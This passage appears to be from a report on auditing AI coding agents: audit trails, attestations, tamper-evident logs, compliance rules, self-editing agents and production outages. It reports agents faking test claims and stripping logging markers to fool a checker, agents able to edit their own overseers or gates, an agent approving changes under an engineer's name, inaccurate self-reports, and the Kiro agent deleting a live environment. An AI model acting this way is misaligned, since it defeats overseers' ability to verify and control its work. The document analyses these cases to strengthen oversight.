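"Works" in the last column is an overstatement, because even with every item in place, a fresh run would probably produce a different edit. Only a replay of the recorded responses would return the same one. Without the recordings, the colleague can run the agent many times on the same task under the same conditions and count how often it finds a comparable speed-up. The pictures and the processor matter for regenerating the edit because they affect the timings, and the agent chose each edit after seeing the timings of earlier ones.

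If the record includes only the average saving of 0.60 seconds, and not the 20 pairs of timings behind it, a colleague who measures a saving of 0.40 seconds can't tell whether the two results agree.

A missing lock file can do more damage, because the build may still succeed. If it pulls in a newer version of an image library that already reuses memory, the edit saves almost nothing, and the colleague may wrongly conclude that the original gain was luck. If only the last four items are missing, the team can still rebuild the program and check the speed-up, because the commit contains the edit.

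## What an audit trail must record, and what auditors ask for

A colleague who can rebuild the compression program and repeat its timings still doesn't know who asked for the edit or what approved it. For that, a company needs an *audit trail*, a record from which an outsider can establish who or what made, tested and approved a change. Khan and Kumar K S (2026), in *Soei*, list four questions that the record of an agent's work should answer:

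1. Which agent, session and model produced this exact version, and on whose instruction?
2. What independent evidence shows that the change works, and is that evidence newer than the change?
3. Is the record complete and untampered, and can someone replay the decision?
4. Did sensitive data enter the record or leave the machine?

### How often an agent's work ended unchecked

Soei is also the name of their prototype, which builds such a record from the session logs of the Copilot agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor. It reads the logs without steering the agent. It turns each entry into a standard event, such as an edit, a check or a completed to-do, and counts an edit only once the log shows that it succeeded. Before saving anything, it drops all prompts, messages and file contents and replaces file names with hashes. It then divides each session into *episodes*, each lasting from one human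 prompt to the next, and looks for any check that ran after the last code edit. Running the tests, building the program, running the changed file and opening the page in a browser all count as checks.

The data came from 45 working sessions on Khan's own computer between April and October 2026. Of the 893 episodes in which the agent edited code, the prototype found no later check in 224, or 25.1%. Khan then inspected 30 random episodes with each label. The label "unverified" was right in 25 of 30 cases and "verified" in 29 of 30, so the corrected share is

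0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 23.4%,

with a 95% interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. To-dos did worse. The agent marked 322 of them complete after editing files, and for 57.8% of those it had run no check between the edit and the tick.

These figures depend heavily on what counts as a check. An early version of the rules put the unverified share at 42.1% because it missed many of the agent's informal checks. Formal tests made up only 4.5% of all checks. The prototype also can't tell whether a check passed, so an episode that ended with a failed test counts as verified. But Khan may have tested some of the unverified work by hand, and a later episode or a test server may have run the missing check. The 23.4% is therefore not the share of merged changes that nobody tested, and it describes one developer with one tool. It does show that recording that the agent finished is a poor substitute for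 recording the last check.

The prototype only partly answers the paper's first question. The paper's sample event identifies the session but has no field for the model or the person who gave the instruction. It identifies a file by a hash of its name, not its contents, so it can't distinguish two versions of the same file.

### What version history leaves out

Most teams already have a partial audit trail in Git. A commit contains the files, a link to the previous commit, a message, two dates, and the names of the author and committer, though anyone can enter any name in those fields. The hosting platform also records the reviews, the test results and the account that opened the pull request.

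The command `git blame` lists the commit and author behind each line, but as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out, it doesn't show whether a person or an AI made the change. The submitting account is also unreliable evidence of authorship, which is a premise of *AgenTag* (2026), a paper that tries to recognise agents from their habits in pull requests. Sharing an account hides people as well. If ten engineers start jobs through one bot, the history records only the bot's name.

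Version history also omits the instruction, the model version and the failed attempts. *Between the Commits* (Leith, 2026) describes how Claude wrote all 21,000 lines of a tool for analysing Apple's software, over 25 sessions and 210 commits. Leith published the surviving session transcripts alongside the code. In 15 of 105 pieces of coding work, the tests exposed an error that Claude fixed before committing, so the commits contain no trace of it. Eight of these errors were in new tests, four were in the program itself, and in three Claude had failed to update something that depended on a correct change.

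Failed attempts matter to an auditor because a pass on the sixth try is weaker evidence than a pass on the first, as with Spotify's judge.

The transcripts that contain all this are deleted after 30 days by default, and Leith lost some before noticing. An auditor who arrives a year later would find only the commits. But keeping every transcript is a security risk, because agents copy passwords into their messages and commands, and one working password or access key is enough for a break-in. Khan and Kumar K S found text that looked like a password or access key in 1,326 log records from 16 of the 45 sessions. Many of those matches may be harmless, and the ones they were most confident about contained five distinct keys.

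Soei's own record stores no text, so, as expected, it contained no such matches, but an auditor also can't use it to see what the engineer asked for. A team could instead keep the full instructions in a store with restricted access and put only a hash of each one in the general record. Even a record with no matches doesn't rule out that the agent sent a password to an outside server. To check that, the team needs a log of the agent's network connections.

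### Marking the lines an agent wrote

The simplest way to mark an agent's work is a line at the end of the commit message. According to Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance*, the Linux kernel project uses "Assisted-by", followed by the agent and model version. The project forbids agents to add the older "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can legally certify the right to contribute the code. Attested Delivery advises against listing an agent as a co-author, and describes a case in which a tool rewrote the authorship information after the developer had last looked at it. All these lines are ordinary text, and IETF's *Identity-Attributed Commits* (2026), a draft internet standard, objects that a sign-off contains no cryptographic proof of who made it.

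A line in the commit message also covers the whole commit, even if a person wrote half of it. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a format proposed by the maker of a code editor, marks ranges of lines of code instead. It records each range's contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can also include the model's name, a link to the conversation, and a hash that helps a tool find the lines if they move. To trace a line, an engineer uses `git blame` to find the commit that last touched it, then looks up the record for that commit.

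Agent Trace suits a team that wants to know how much of its code came from which model, but it has large gaps as an audit record. Most fields are optional, and the smallest valid example records only that AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of one file, with no commit or model. The format has no standard field for the person who gave the instruction or for a signature. It doesn't specify where to store the records or what to do when a team combines or rewrites commits, which changes the identifiers that the records depend on. It also attaches authorship to lines in the new version, so it has no obvious way to record deletions by an agent.

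Leith found that Git often loses the history of lines moved when someone splits a large file, and had to search for the text and then for the surrounding function's name to recover it. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, puts Agent Trace in its "Assess" category, which it uses for tools worth exploring.

### Signed statements about a change

An *attestation* is a signed, machine-readable statement about how a piece of software was produced or checked. In the widely used in-toto format, it contains a hash identifying its subject, the type of claim, and the details. For example, a test server could sign a statement that a particular commit passed a set of tests at 14:07. An auditor can then detect an altered commit by its mismatched hash and an altered statement by its invalid signature.

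A valid signature shows that the holder of a key made the statement, not that the statement is true, so it matters who holds the key. If the agent can use the test server's key, it can sign results for tests that never ran.

An industry standard named Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, or SLSA, defines what such statements should establish about source code. SLSA's *Source* requirements have four levels:

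| Level | What the organisation must do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Keep the code in a version control system |
| 2 | Preserve its history, and issue attestations of who changed what and when |
| 3 | Enforce its own stated rules, such as passing tests, without gaps |
| 4 | Have two trusted persons agree to every change |

The platform must create the attestations when the change happens, so a team can't produce them afterward for an audit. If the team turns off a rule to ship an urgent fix, it can claim continuous enforcement of that rule only from a later version.

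SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so an engineer's change that only an agent has approved can reach Level 3 but doesn't meet Level 4's basic rule of two-person review. An organisation may permanently exempt a "trusted robot" from that rule. SLSA's examples are Dependabot, which updates outside libraries, and bots that copy code between repositories. A coding agent fits this exception badly because the definition requires that no one person acting alone can influence the robot's identity or code, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt and every file it reads. A customer who is told only the level can't tell how many changes used the exception. The attestations could show this, but SLSA leaves their format to each platform.

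Proposals for agents mostly build on these parts. TODO Group (2026) describes a demonstration named OpenFab, in which an agent turns a request into a specification with checkable criteria, writes the code, runs the checks and produces a signed attestation if they pass. A set number of people must then approve, and their approvals become part of the record. OpenFab also keeps the agent's standing instructions in a versioned file. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for records of agent sessions, so that an outsider could verify what an agent did. That draft expired in August 2026.

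### Logs that an agent can't rewrite

An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence, even if the agent has no reason to mislead. Leith had two language models check Claude's statements against the code, the transcripts and later events. The models rated 22% to 23% of Claude's responses as containing at least one factual error. Single checkable facts were right about 94% of the time, and explanations of failures were right about 90% of the time.

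In one case, Claude told the user that a file was missing because it existed only in Claude's separate environment. Twelve lines later in the log, Claude looked for the file there and didn't find it, because an earlier fault had stopped Claude from creating it. In another case, Claude wrote that four functions ran "millions of times", half a minute after measuring that the busiest ran fewer than 300,000 times. The decision log that Osmani wants agents to attach to pull requests can still help a reviewer understand a change, but it can't establish that the tests passed.

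Each fact should therefore come from the system that produced it. The test server records the test results, and the code platform records the merge. Even then, a log has to distinguish requests from results. Of the 3,548 edits that the agent requested in Khan's sessions, 40 failed or never finished, so a log of requests alone would include 40 edits that were never completed.

The agent also shouldn't be able to change the log afterwards. An *append-only* log accepts new entries but no edits or deletions, and works best under an account that neither the agent nor its engineer controls. A *hash-linked* log makes changes detectable. Each entry *e* gets a hash *h* computed from its own contents and the previous entry's hash:

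*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ followed by *e*ₙ).

If someone changes entry 500, its hash changes, so the hashes stored from that entry on no longer match. Khan and Kumar K S tested this by altering one event in the middle of their record, and the check detected the change. Their record stored five months of work as 42,398 events in 15 MB, a fifth of the size of the original logs, and checking the whole chain took 0.34 seconds.

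That speed also helps a forger. Anyone who can replace the whole file can change entry 500 and recompute every later hash in well under a second, making the chain valid again. Removing the last hundred entries is even easier, because the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Regularly copying the latest hash and the number of entries to a place the forger can't reach, such as a separate company account or the auditor's own system, guards against both. Soei keeps its record on the developer's machine, so it would need such a copy. No chain can reveal events that were never logged, or edits made to a session log before Soei read it.

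### The record of one accepted deletion

In the earlier example, an agent deletes a function that no other code seems to call, and a gate approves the change without anyone reading it. The table uses invented entries to show what a useful record of this change might contain.

| Item | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Commit 7c1e, which the platform merged as e55a | Code platform |
| Requester | Ana Lind, who started clean-up job 14 | Sign-in system |
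| Instruction | Runbook "remove unused functions", version 12, and a hash of the full prompt | Harness |
| Agent | Exact model and harness versions, session number, bot account | Harness |
| Failed attempts | One, when the build failed at 13:51 | Harness |
| Last edit | 29 lines deleted from `reports.py` at 14:02 | Harness |
| Checks | Build and 1,912 tests passed on 7c1e at 14:07 and on e55a at 14:15 | Test server |
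| Risk decision | Low, under rule 6 of policy version 31, with the AI reviewer's model version and reasons | Gate |
| Approval | By software at 14:08; no human review | Gate |
| Merge and release | Merged at 14:16, in service from 15:30 | Platform and release system |
| Sensitive data | No passwords found in the session; list of outside connections | Log service |
| Integrity | Entry 88,214, linked to 88,213; latest hash copied to a separate account | Log service |

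The second test run matters because customers use e55a, which combines the deletion with other people's newer code. Tests on 7c1e alone would cover only a version that never went into service. Under SLSA's review rule, an approval likewise counts only for the final version, so any later edit needs a new approval.

Suppose that in January the tax report for one country fails because the program assembles the deleted function's name at runtime. `git blame` can't find the deletion, since the lines are gone, but searching the history for the function's name leads to commit e55a. Its record shows that all the tests passed, so none of them can have run that report. It also shows that version 12 of the runbook caused the deletion, so the team can list every other function that version removed and check for the same mistake. If the history contained only the bot's name, the team would have to examine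 everything the bot had ever deleted. The record also includes the reasons the AI reviewer gave, but it isn't enough to determine whether the reviewer should have noticed the danger.

### Do the rules require a human reviewer?

Companies that approve code changes automatically often have to satisfy outside auditors. Phamous and colleagues, one of whom heads Vercel's compliance work, write that compliance frameworks require a "well-defined change management program, not specifically manual peer review". The frameworks' texts support this claim to different degrees.

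It holds up best for SOC 2, a report in which an independent auditor assesses how a service company protects its customers' data. The auditor applies criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Criterion CC8.1 in the AICPA's *Trust Services Criteria* (2020) requires a company to authorise, design, document, test and approve its changes. The accompanying guidance includes the line "A process is in place to approve system changes prior to implementation", and neither mentions a human reviewer.

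Two other parts of the text are harder for an automated pipeline to satisfy. Under the guidance, someone should authorise a change before development starts. For an overnight loop that generates its own edits, a company would have to point to a standing authorisation, such as an approved runbook. Under criterion CC6.3, companies should also consider *segregation of duties*, meaning that nobody should control every step of a sensitive process. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, the 2022 guidance emphasises that no one should approve or test their own work. An auditor could reasonably object if one model writes a change, writes its tests and approves it.

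A company can meet a criterion without having a control for every point in this guidance, according to the accounting firm AAFCPAs (2023), and Colby (2023) notes in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports* that the 2022 update left the criteria themselves unchanged. The criteria don't prescribe particular controls, so the auditor tests the ones that the company has chosen. If the company's policy still requires a second engineer to approve every change, automatic approval violates that policy, even though SOC 2 doesn't require a second engineer's approval.

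PCI DSS, the security standard for payment cards, is more specific and requires a review of all custom software before release. According to the copy of the standard on WithPCI, the review may be manual, automated or both, but Requirement 6.2.3.1 applies only to manual reviews. It requires a reviewer other than the author, and approval by a manager who is neither the author nor the reviewer. Oddly, a company that adds a human review takes on duties it would avoid with a fully automated one. It is also unclear from the text whether an engineer who prompted an agent is the author of the resulting code or can review it.

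The PCI Security Standards Council, which writes the standard, is stricter in its guidance on AI. Its *AI Principles* state that "the entirety of the creation and deployment pipeline should not be fully automated" and that a human should always be involved in the process and responsible for overseeing it. This doesn't require a person to read every change, and an engineer who sets the policy and watches the results might be enough. But a payment company would go against the guidance if it let agents write, approve and release code with nobody in charge of the whole process.

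The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law, requires the management of listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. Section 404, which contains this requirement, doesn't mention code review. But a faulty change to the program that adds up revenue can put wrong figures into the accounts, so a company has to show that it controls such changes. A SOC 2 report may not help because, as AAFCPAs points out, it doesn't cover financial reporting. Meta keeps code within the Act's scope out of RADAR and sends it to a person, but this is a cautious choice and doesn't show that the law requires it.

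Khan and Kumar K S match their record to two articles of the EU's AI Act, but these have limited relevance to code review. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, and Article 14 requires effective human oversight of them. High-risk uses include hiring and credit decisions, but an agent that repairs an invoice page would not normally qualify. Even if a company's product is a high-risk system, both articles concern how it behaves in use, and neither requires a person to approve each edit to its code. Article 17 is more relevant because it requires the provider to have procedures for managing modifications.

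The Act, as adopted in 2024, set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for those built into regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Companies should check the amended text before relying on either set of dates.

### What companies show their auditors

Before it expanded automatic approval, Intercom brought in its auditors, Schellman, to confirm that the process and its evidence would satisfy SOC 2 and several other frameworks. For each change that AI approves, Intercom keeps the review comments, the approval decision, the test results and the merge under a searchable label. The company argues that an auditor expects the same evidence whoever approved the change. Its post describes the work with Schellman but includes no opinion from the auditors.

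Vercel's classifier saves the lines it considered, a summary of the change, its reasoning and the risk label, while many of Vercel's human approvals record only a click. A model generated the reasoning, so it deserves the same caution as an agent's other explanations. The quoted lines are more useful to an auditor, who can compare them with the change.

*Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes two documents that the backup company Rewind prepared for its auditors. One connects each relevant control to the part of the system that meets it and to the evidence on file. The other assesses 13 ways automatic approval could fail, from a malicious change to a model update that makes reviews worse. Rewind's AI reviewers report what they find, but a short conventional program applies the written policy and makes the decision. The company can therefore show which rule led to an approval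 without explaining a model's behaviour. Each quarter, it plans to compare revert rates, read a sample of the AI's comments, and file the result as evidence.

Rewind also separates duties by requiring a person to merge any pull request that an agent or bot opened, even if the AI has approved it. That person becomes accountable for the change. The rule ensures that someone is named, but not that they read the code. It also depends on which account opened the pull request. If an engineer submits an agent's work under their own name, the AI can be the only reviewer, and GitHub can merge the change automatically if the engineer has enabled that option. When North's post appeared, the system had been approving changes for about a week, so it had little history for an auditor to examine.

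Auditors commonly test a control by picking a sample of changes and asking for the record of each. With tens of thousands of changes, a small sample reveals little about rare failures. If all 25 records in a random sample are in order, up to 11% of the rest could still be faulty, at 95% confidence. If the records are structured, a program can instead check every merge of the year and list those with a missing approval, a test result older than the last edit, or a policy version that was not in force.

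Such a program would have passed all the changes at Manji's company, because they satisfied the approval rule. An agent had given some of the approvals under Manji's name, but an auditor could have discovered this only from the session transcripts, or if the agent had used a separate login.

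## Agents that change their own instructions, memory and code

In the audit example, the record showed that a bad deletion came from version 12 of a runbook. People usually write instructions like these, but some agents now write their own. They also save notes for later sessions, build tools and rewrite the harness that runs them.

A faulty edit to an agent's instructions, memory or code can affect everything the agent does next, not just one part of the product. Suppose an agent makes 40 changes a day and a new instruction spoils one in 20. After five days the product contains ten faulty changes in unrelated places, and they remain after the instruction is deleted. The edit can also weaken the review of later edits, for instance if the agent that reviews code reads the same instruction file as the agent that writes it.

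### From notes to weights

The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these changes by depth. Changes to memory, instructions and tools are the shallowest, changes to the harness are deeper, and changes to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are the deepest. A deeper change can influence more decisions, and its effects are harder to trace and reverse. The table splits the shallowest group and gives a workable routine for each kind of change.

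| What changes | Versions | Test | Undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory notes | Often none, unless the team copies the notes into Git | Rerun tasks with and without the note | Delete the note and its copies |
| Instruction files | Git commits | The same, plus a check of the file's format | Revert the commit |
| Tools | Git commits | The tool's own tests, then whole tasks | Revert, and remove instructions that mention the tool |
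| Harness code | Git commits and release numbers | A benchmark of the whole agent | Restart the old version from a program the agent can't edit |
| Model weights | Saved copies, called checkpoints | The full set of evaluations | Load an earlier checkpoint |

Memory is the easiest of these to change and often has the poorest records. In the Quran-recitation study, Claude Code saved notes for "future runs" in its permanent memory, where a Git revert wouldn't have touched them. Notes that were correct when written can also mislead the agent later. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) tested the memory of a coding agent that edits its own harness. Some of the stored lessons had gone out of date, and the agent sometimes retrieved lessons from the wrong subject.

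Changes to a model's weights are harder to inspect and undo than changes to its instructions or code. A team that trains its own model can save every checkpoint, but it can't read the difference between two checkpoints as it would read a code diff. Restoring an earlier checkpoint removes everything the model has learned since, good and bad. The closest equivalent to deleting a single rule is to retrain the model without the faulty examples. Zhou and colleagues find that products mostly change the parts people can inspect, such as instructions and harness code.

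### Keeping an update, and showing that it helps

Zhou and colleagues also distinguish keeping an update from showing that it helps. An agent keeps an update if it saves the change and uses it in later work. To show that the update helps, a team has to compare agents with and without it on held-out tasks, under the same conditions, and report what got worse and what it cost.

The best-known early system met only part of this standard. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, describe SICA, an agent that edits its own code. In each round, the best version so far read the results of all earlier versions, chose one improvement and programmed it. The loop then scored the new version by

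*U* = 0.5 × accuracy + 0.25 × (1 − cost/$10) + 0.25 × (1 − time/300 seconds),

and halved the score for a task if the agent ran out of time. A version that lost ten points of accuracy could make up for it by finishing 60 seconds sooner.

Over 15 rounds, which cost about $7,000, accuracy on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to 53%. The standard errors were about 5 and 7 points respectively, so the rise is too large to be luck. But 53% was the highest of 16 scores, and the same tasks were used to guide the search, so keeping whichever version scored better probably inflated the result. Progress was also uneven, with accuracy falling from 44% to 27% in round 13 before peaking in round 14.

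Many of the early gains came from quicker ways to edit files. Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge that their five-minute limit may have lowered the starting score, so part of the improvement was speed. The agent improved little on mathematics and science questions, which the underlying model already answered well.

Ouroboros, from August 2026, scored 86.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, after its developers, Razzhigaev and colleagues, removed one success that had exploited a weak test. That was the best reported result, but it doesn't show that self-editing improved the agent, because they switched self-editing off for all their benchmarks and compared Ouroboros with other agents rather than with its own earlier versions. On 655 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Ouroboros solved 58.2% and Codex with the same model solved 59.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

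The self-editing took place in a separate deployment named Hope, which talked with about 3,600 people over 161 days and made 1,085 commits to its own code. When users reported that it sometimes sent a message twice, for example, Hope added a guard against duplicates. It also kept a register of recurring faults and their repairs, with 659 recurrences in 40 classes. The published total doesn't separate recurrences before a repair from those after it, so it doesn't show whether the repairs worked.

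### Keeping the gate out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the code that judges it. The Darwin Gödel Machine, another self-rewriting system from 2025, produced an early case of this kind of specification gaming. Its developers found that agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when they hadn't. A checking function looked for such claims using markers that the harness logged whenever an agent used a tool. One version of the agent removed the markers, against its instructions, and the function then reported no false claims. SICA had a similar weakness. A second model watched the agent for signs that it was stuck or off course, but the agent could edit that overseer too.

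Ouroboros has stronger protection. A supervisor program outside the agent's repository starts and stops it. When the agent proposes a commit, the system runs fixed checks and computes a hash of the change. Several models then review the change, and the system computes the hash again before committing, so the agent can't swap in different code after approval. Ordinary editing tools can't write to the governance files, which include a list of principles that reviewers apply. The operator's stop command goes to the supervisor before the agent can process it, and the spending limit is also outside the agent's control.

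Some of this depends on settings the owner chooses. In one mode, the agent may edit protected files if the reviewers agree. A review of the whole repository, which could reveal that a small edit weakens a check elsewhere in the code, runs only in another optional mode. The agent can also change its behaviour without editing the code, by sending its requests to a model that refuses fewer of them. Razzhigaev and colleagues therefore treat a change of model as a configuration change that needs an audit.

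In a recent period, the reviewers blocked 63.5% of Hope's proposed edits. At that rate, only about 556 of its 1,522 reviewed attempts would have passed, yet Hope made 1,085 commits. Either the reviewers were more lenient earlier, or some commits were not among those 1,522 attempts. Nobody reports how many of the blocked edits were harmful, or how many harmful edits passed.

One of Hope's accepted edits also changed a review process. Hope's deep reviews of its own code kept failing because the material was too long for the model, so it rewrote the part that selects the material to favour files central to the program. This stopped the failures, but it also meant that the agent had influenced which of its files a reviewer would see. A small file that few others use, such as a permission check, could be left out of the review.

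*The Kitchen Loop* (Roy, 2026) describes a loop that repaired its own alarms. An agent uses a product as a customer would, reports whatever breaks, fixes it, merges the fix and runs regression tests, which check that old features still work. Over more than 285 rounds on two financial products, the loop merged more than 1,094 pull requests, and its tests detected no regressions.

By default, the loop pauses only after three consecutive rounds of failed regression tests. If a quality measure declines for three rounds, the operator gets only a warning, although the paper's summary describes gates that halt the loop when quality falls.

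The loop found that one quality gate was treating claims it couldn't verify as if they were false, and changed the gate. It also added a setting to silence an alarm that had wrongly reported for nine rounds that a component was dead. Both repairs may have been correct, but the pass rate of the factual checks rose from 76–91% to 100% while the loop was changing the checks, so a more lenient gate may explain part of the rise.

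Roy's *canaries*, deliberately bad inputs that the gate should reject, are a partial safeguard. The gate caught all of the most obvious ones throughout. Its catch rate for a subtler group of five rose from 33% to 100% after the loop turned the patterns the gate had missed into fixed rules. Those rules may catch bad inputs in general, or mainly those five.

For about 20 rounds, between rounds 53 and 74, a missing access key left one product's demonstration tests unable to detect faults. The loop's longest streak without finding a new bug, rounds 55 to 70, falls inside that period. The missing key may not explain the streak, because a different phase of the loop looks for new bugs, but the overlap makes the streak weaker evidence of a mature product. People also had to revert merges in which a model had silently undone earlier work, so "zero regressions" means only that the tests detected none.

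A team can avoid much of this by running the gate from a separate repository, under an account the agent can't use. Any change to the gate should have to pass the existing version, as changes to the policy file do in Claude Approvals. The team can also keep a hidden set of bad changes and run them through the gate after every edit to it. If the gate accepts a change it used to reject, the edit has weakened it.

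### Rules that come from review comments

An instruction file is easier to control than a harness because people can read it. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a Microsoft team that adds a rule whenever an accepted review comment points to a mistake that could recur. Each rule has an identifier, a scope, a reason, a date and a "Traced To" field that names the comment or event that prompted it. All the team's agents load the file at the start of a session and run a checklist based on it before they submit code.

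In four weeks the file grew from 5 general rules to 18. The team tracked nine kinds of mistake for which it had added rules and reports that none recurred in 74 "exposures". An exposure is one later session counted for one kind of mistake, whatever the agent did in it. Only four of the 11 sessions consisted of writing code for a pull request, so in many exposures the agent may have had no chance to make the mistake. There was also no comparison group without the rules, as Aggarwal and Ghalaty acknowledge. The team kept its updates, but the study can't show how much they helped.

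Tracing rules to their sources is still useful, because a team can check the rules from less trusted sources more closely. Only 7 of the 18 rules came from human reviewers, while four came from review bots, four from "proactive analysis" and three from production errors. The automatic validation checks that the file has the required sections, but not whether the rules are true.

In *Closing the Loop*, Sechdeva describes how Salesforce automated turning reviewers' comments into rules. One agent writes "skills", which are folders of instructions for other agents, and a weekly loop edits that agent's own instructions. The loop runs only if people have merged at least 15 new skills and no earlier improvement is still waiting for review. It collects the comments, groups similar ones and ranks them by frequency and severity. An editing agent may then make up to five improvements and change up to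 100 lines.

The new version has to pass three tests. The first uses 20 requests, ten that should activate the skill and ten that should not, with more than 80 other skills loaded. In the second, a script checks 21 formatting rules, and in the third, a language model grades the quality of the text. If any result gets worse, the loop stops. Otherwise it opens a draft pull request for a person to review.

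Over six cycles, the loop changed the instructions twice. When the company's format changed before the seventh cycle, reviewers flagged the same outdated advice in five pull requests, and the loop corrected it. The loop found the drift by counting comments from reviewers who had noticed it, although Sechdeva writes that "No one noticed the drift, but the system did". The company wants skills to merge eventually without a human reviewer, but if reviewers stop commenting, the loop loses the information it depends on.

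Salesforce also uses the loop on its automated code reviewer, which learns from the suggestions that authors accept or dispute. The reviewer may become more accurate, or it may learn to stop raising correct objections that authors dislike. The company already merges changes to evaluation datasets and bot settings automatically because it considers them unable to do much damage. But those files can determine what passes the later checks, so they should have more protection than an ordinary skill.

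### What one paragraph of instructions changed

Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026), in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, measured how much a short text in the instruction file affects an improvement loop. They kept the model (Claude Opus 5), harness, tasks, safety rules and time limits the same, and varied only a statement of values about 135 words long. Depending on the group, the statement favoured bold rewrites ("openness"), the smallest well-tested step ("conservation"), beating the existing record ("enhancement") or the good of everyone the work reaches ("transcendence"). One control group got one sentence saying the agent had no values, and another got a placebo text about rain, birdsong and evening light.

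For each statement, the experiment included ten runs on each of six tasks, with 15 sessions per run. The framework restored the original instruction file before every session, and a separate program scored the results on held-out data. In one task, the agent wrote a program that draws a fishing net around as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible.

| Statement | Held-out score | Lines of code | Score when the agent could revise the statement |
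|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 1,771 | 557,242 |
| No values | 550,220 | 949 | 552,375 |
| Placebo | 549,616 | 869 | 542,313 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 395 | 536,851 |

The agents also chose different methods. Every openness program could search freely for the shape of the net, while every conservation program built it from columns. Compared with no values, openness raised the score by 4% and the amount of code by 87%. AI reviewers rated openness programs harder to maintain, on average, than conservation programs. A company that has to maintain the code for years might prefer a program that scores lower but is easier to maintain.

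Across all six tasks, the agent did better with the openness statement than with no values statement, and worse with the conservation statement, though many differences on single tasks could be due to chance. The statements contain working advice as well as values. The conservation statement tells the agent to treat a solved problem as done and to "bank it and stop", which is bound to lower the score when further gains are rewarded. The study therefore shows that a paragraph can influence the code an agent builds up over 15 sessions, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of values themselves.

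When Liang and colleagues let agents revise their own statements on the fishing task, the gap between the best and worst averages shrank to a third of its original size. The statements grew to several times their original length and became specific to the task. Openness no longer clearly outperformed having no values, and nobody tested whether the revised statements helped with other work. An agent that edits its own instruction file unsupervised may similarly tailor the file to its most recent task.

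### How a plausible wrong rule spreads

One of Aggarwal and Ghalaty's examples shows how a correct comment can become a wrong rule. An agent had written a condition of the form "not A, or not B, or not C". The paper calls this always true and gives the rule as "not A, and not B, and not C". The correction is right when A, B and C exclude each other. An invoice can't be new, open and paid at once, so "not new, or not open, or not paid" is true of every invoice. The rule is wrong when all the conditions can hold at once. The team's own file may word it more carefully, but another team might copy it as printed.

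That team's invoice page should let a customer download an invoice only if they are signed in, own the invoice and have confirmed their email address. The correct code blocks anyone who is not signed in, or not the owner, or not confirmed. An agent that follows the rule changes each "or" to "and", so the page blocks only people who fail all three conditions. The new code allows seven of the eight possible combinations instead of one, and any signed-in customer can download other customers' invoices.

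The usual tests still pass, because a valid customer gets the invoice and an anonymous visitor, who fails all three conditions, does not. The checklist now marks older, correct conditions as mistakes, so the agent wrongly changes those too. An AI reviewer that reads the same file approves the wrong version and may object to the right one. The format check also passes, and the count of recurrences stays at zero because new code no longer contains the forbidden pattern.

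The best time to find the fault is before the rule enters the file. A person who follows the "Traced To" link would see that the comment concerned a single status field, and could limit the rule to such cases. In a real case, Aggarwal and Ghalaty's team narrowed a rule to close every closeable resource because it conflicted with a rule against closing network clients from a shared factory. In the invoice example, no second rule contradicts the faulty one, so nothing draws attention to it.

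The team could also run the agent with and without the rule. If 3% of tasks involve such a condition, a random set of 25 tasks has a 47% chance of containing none. The team should therefore choose tasks that trigger the rule, including some where it shouldn't apply, and test each with one condition missing at a time. A reviewer that hasn't loaded the instruction file gives a more independent opinion than one that has.

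If all this fails, a customer may report seeing another customer's invoice. `git blame` leads to the commit, and the audit record gives the version of the instruction file that the agent had loaded. Comparing that version with earlier ones reveals the rule, and the rule's "Traced To" field leads to the original comment.

Deleting the rule protects only future changes. If it was in force for 15 working days at 40 changes a day, the team has to search 600 changes, about 18 of which contain such a condition. The team also has to check the agent's memory, where the agent may have saved the same rule in its own words.

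## Failures in production, and how accepted changes are undone

Coding agents can contribute to a production failure in two ways. A faulty change can pass the gates, merge and reach customers in a release. Or an agent, or an engineer following its advice, can act directly on a live system, for example by deleting a database. A direct action never goes through a pull request, so neither a risk classifier nor a code reviewer can stop it.

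### Agents with access to live systems

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their AWS spending, was then down for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" (*Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’*).

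Amazon blames user error, a role with the wrong access settings, and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It adds that the failure affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. According to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, Kiro normally needs two people's approval to push changes, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that, by default, Kiro also asks for authorisation before any action.

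The two accounts differ mainly about what to call the events. The outage required both Kiro's deletion of the environment, which Amazon doesn't deny in its statement, and the engineer's overly broad role, which the newspaper's sources don't deny. Amazon is right that a person with that role could have deleted the same environment, but this doesn't show that a person would have been as likely to do so. One senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervening, and called the outages "entirely foreseeable".

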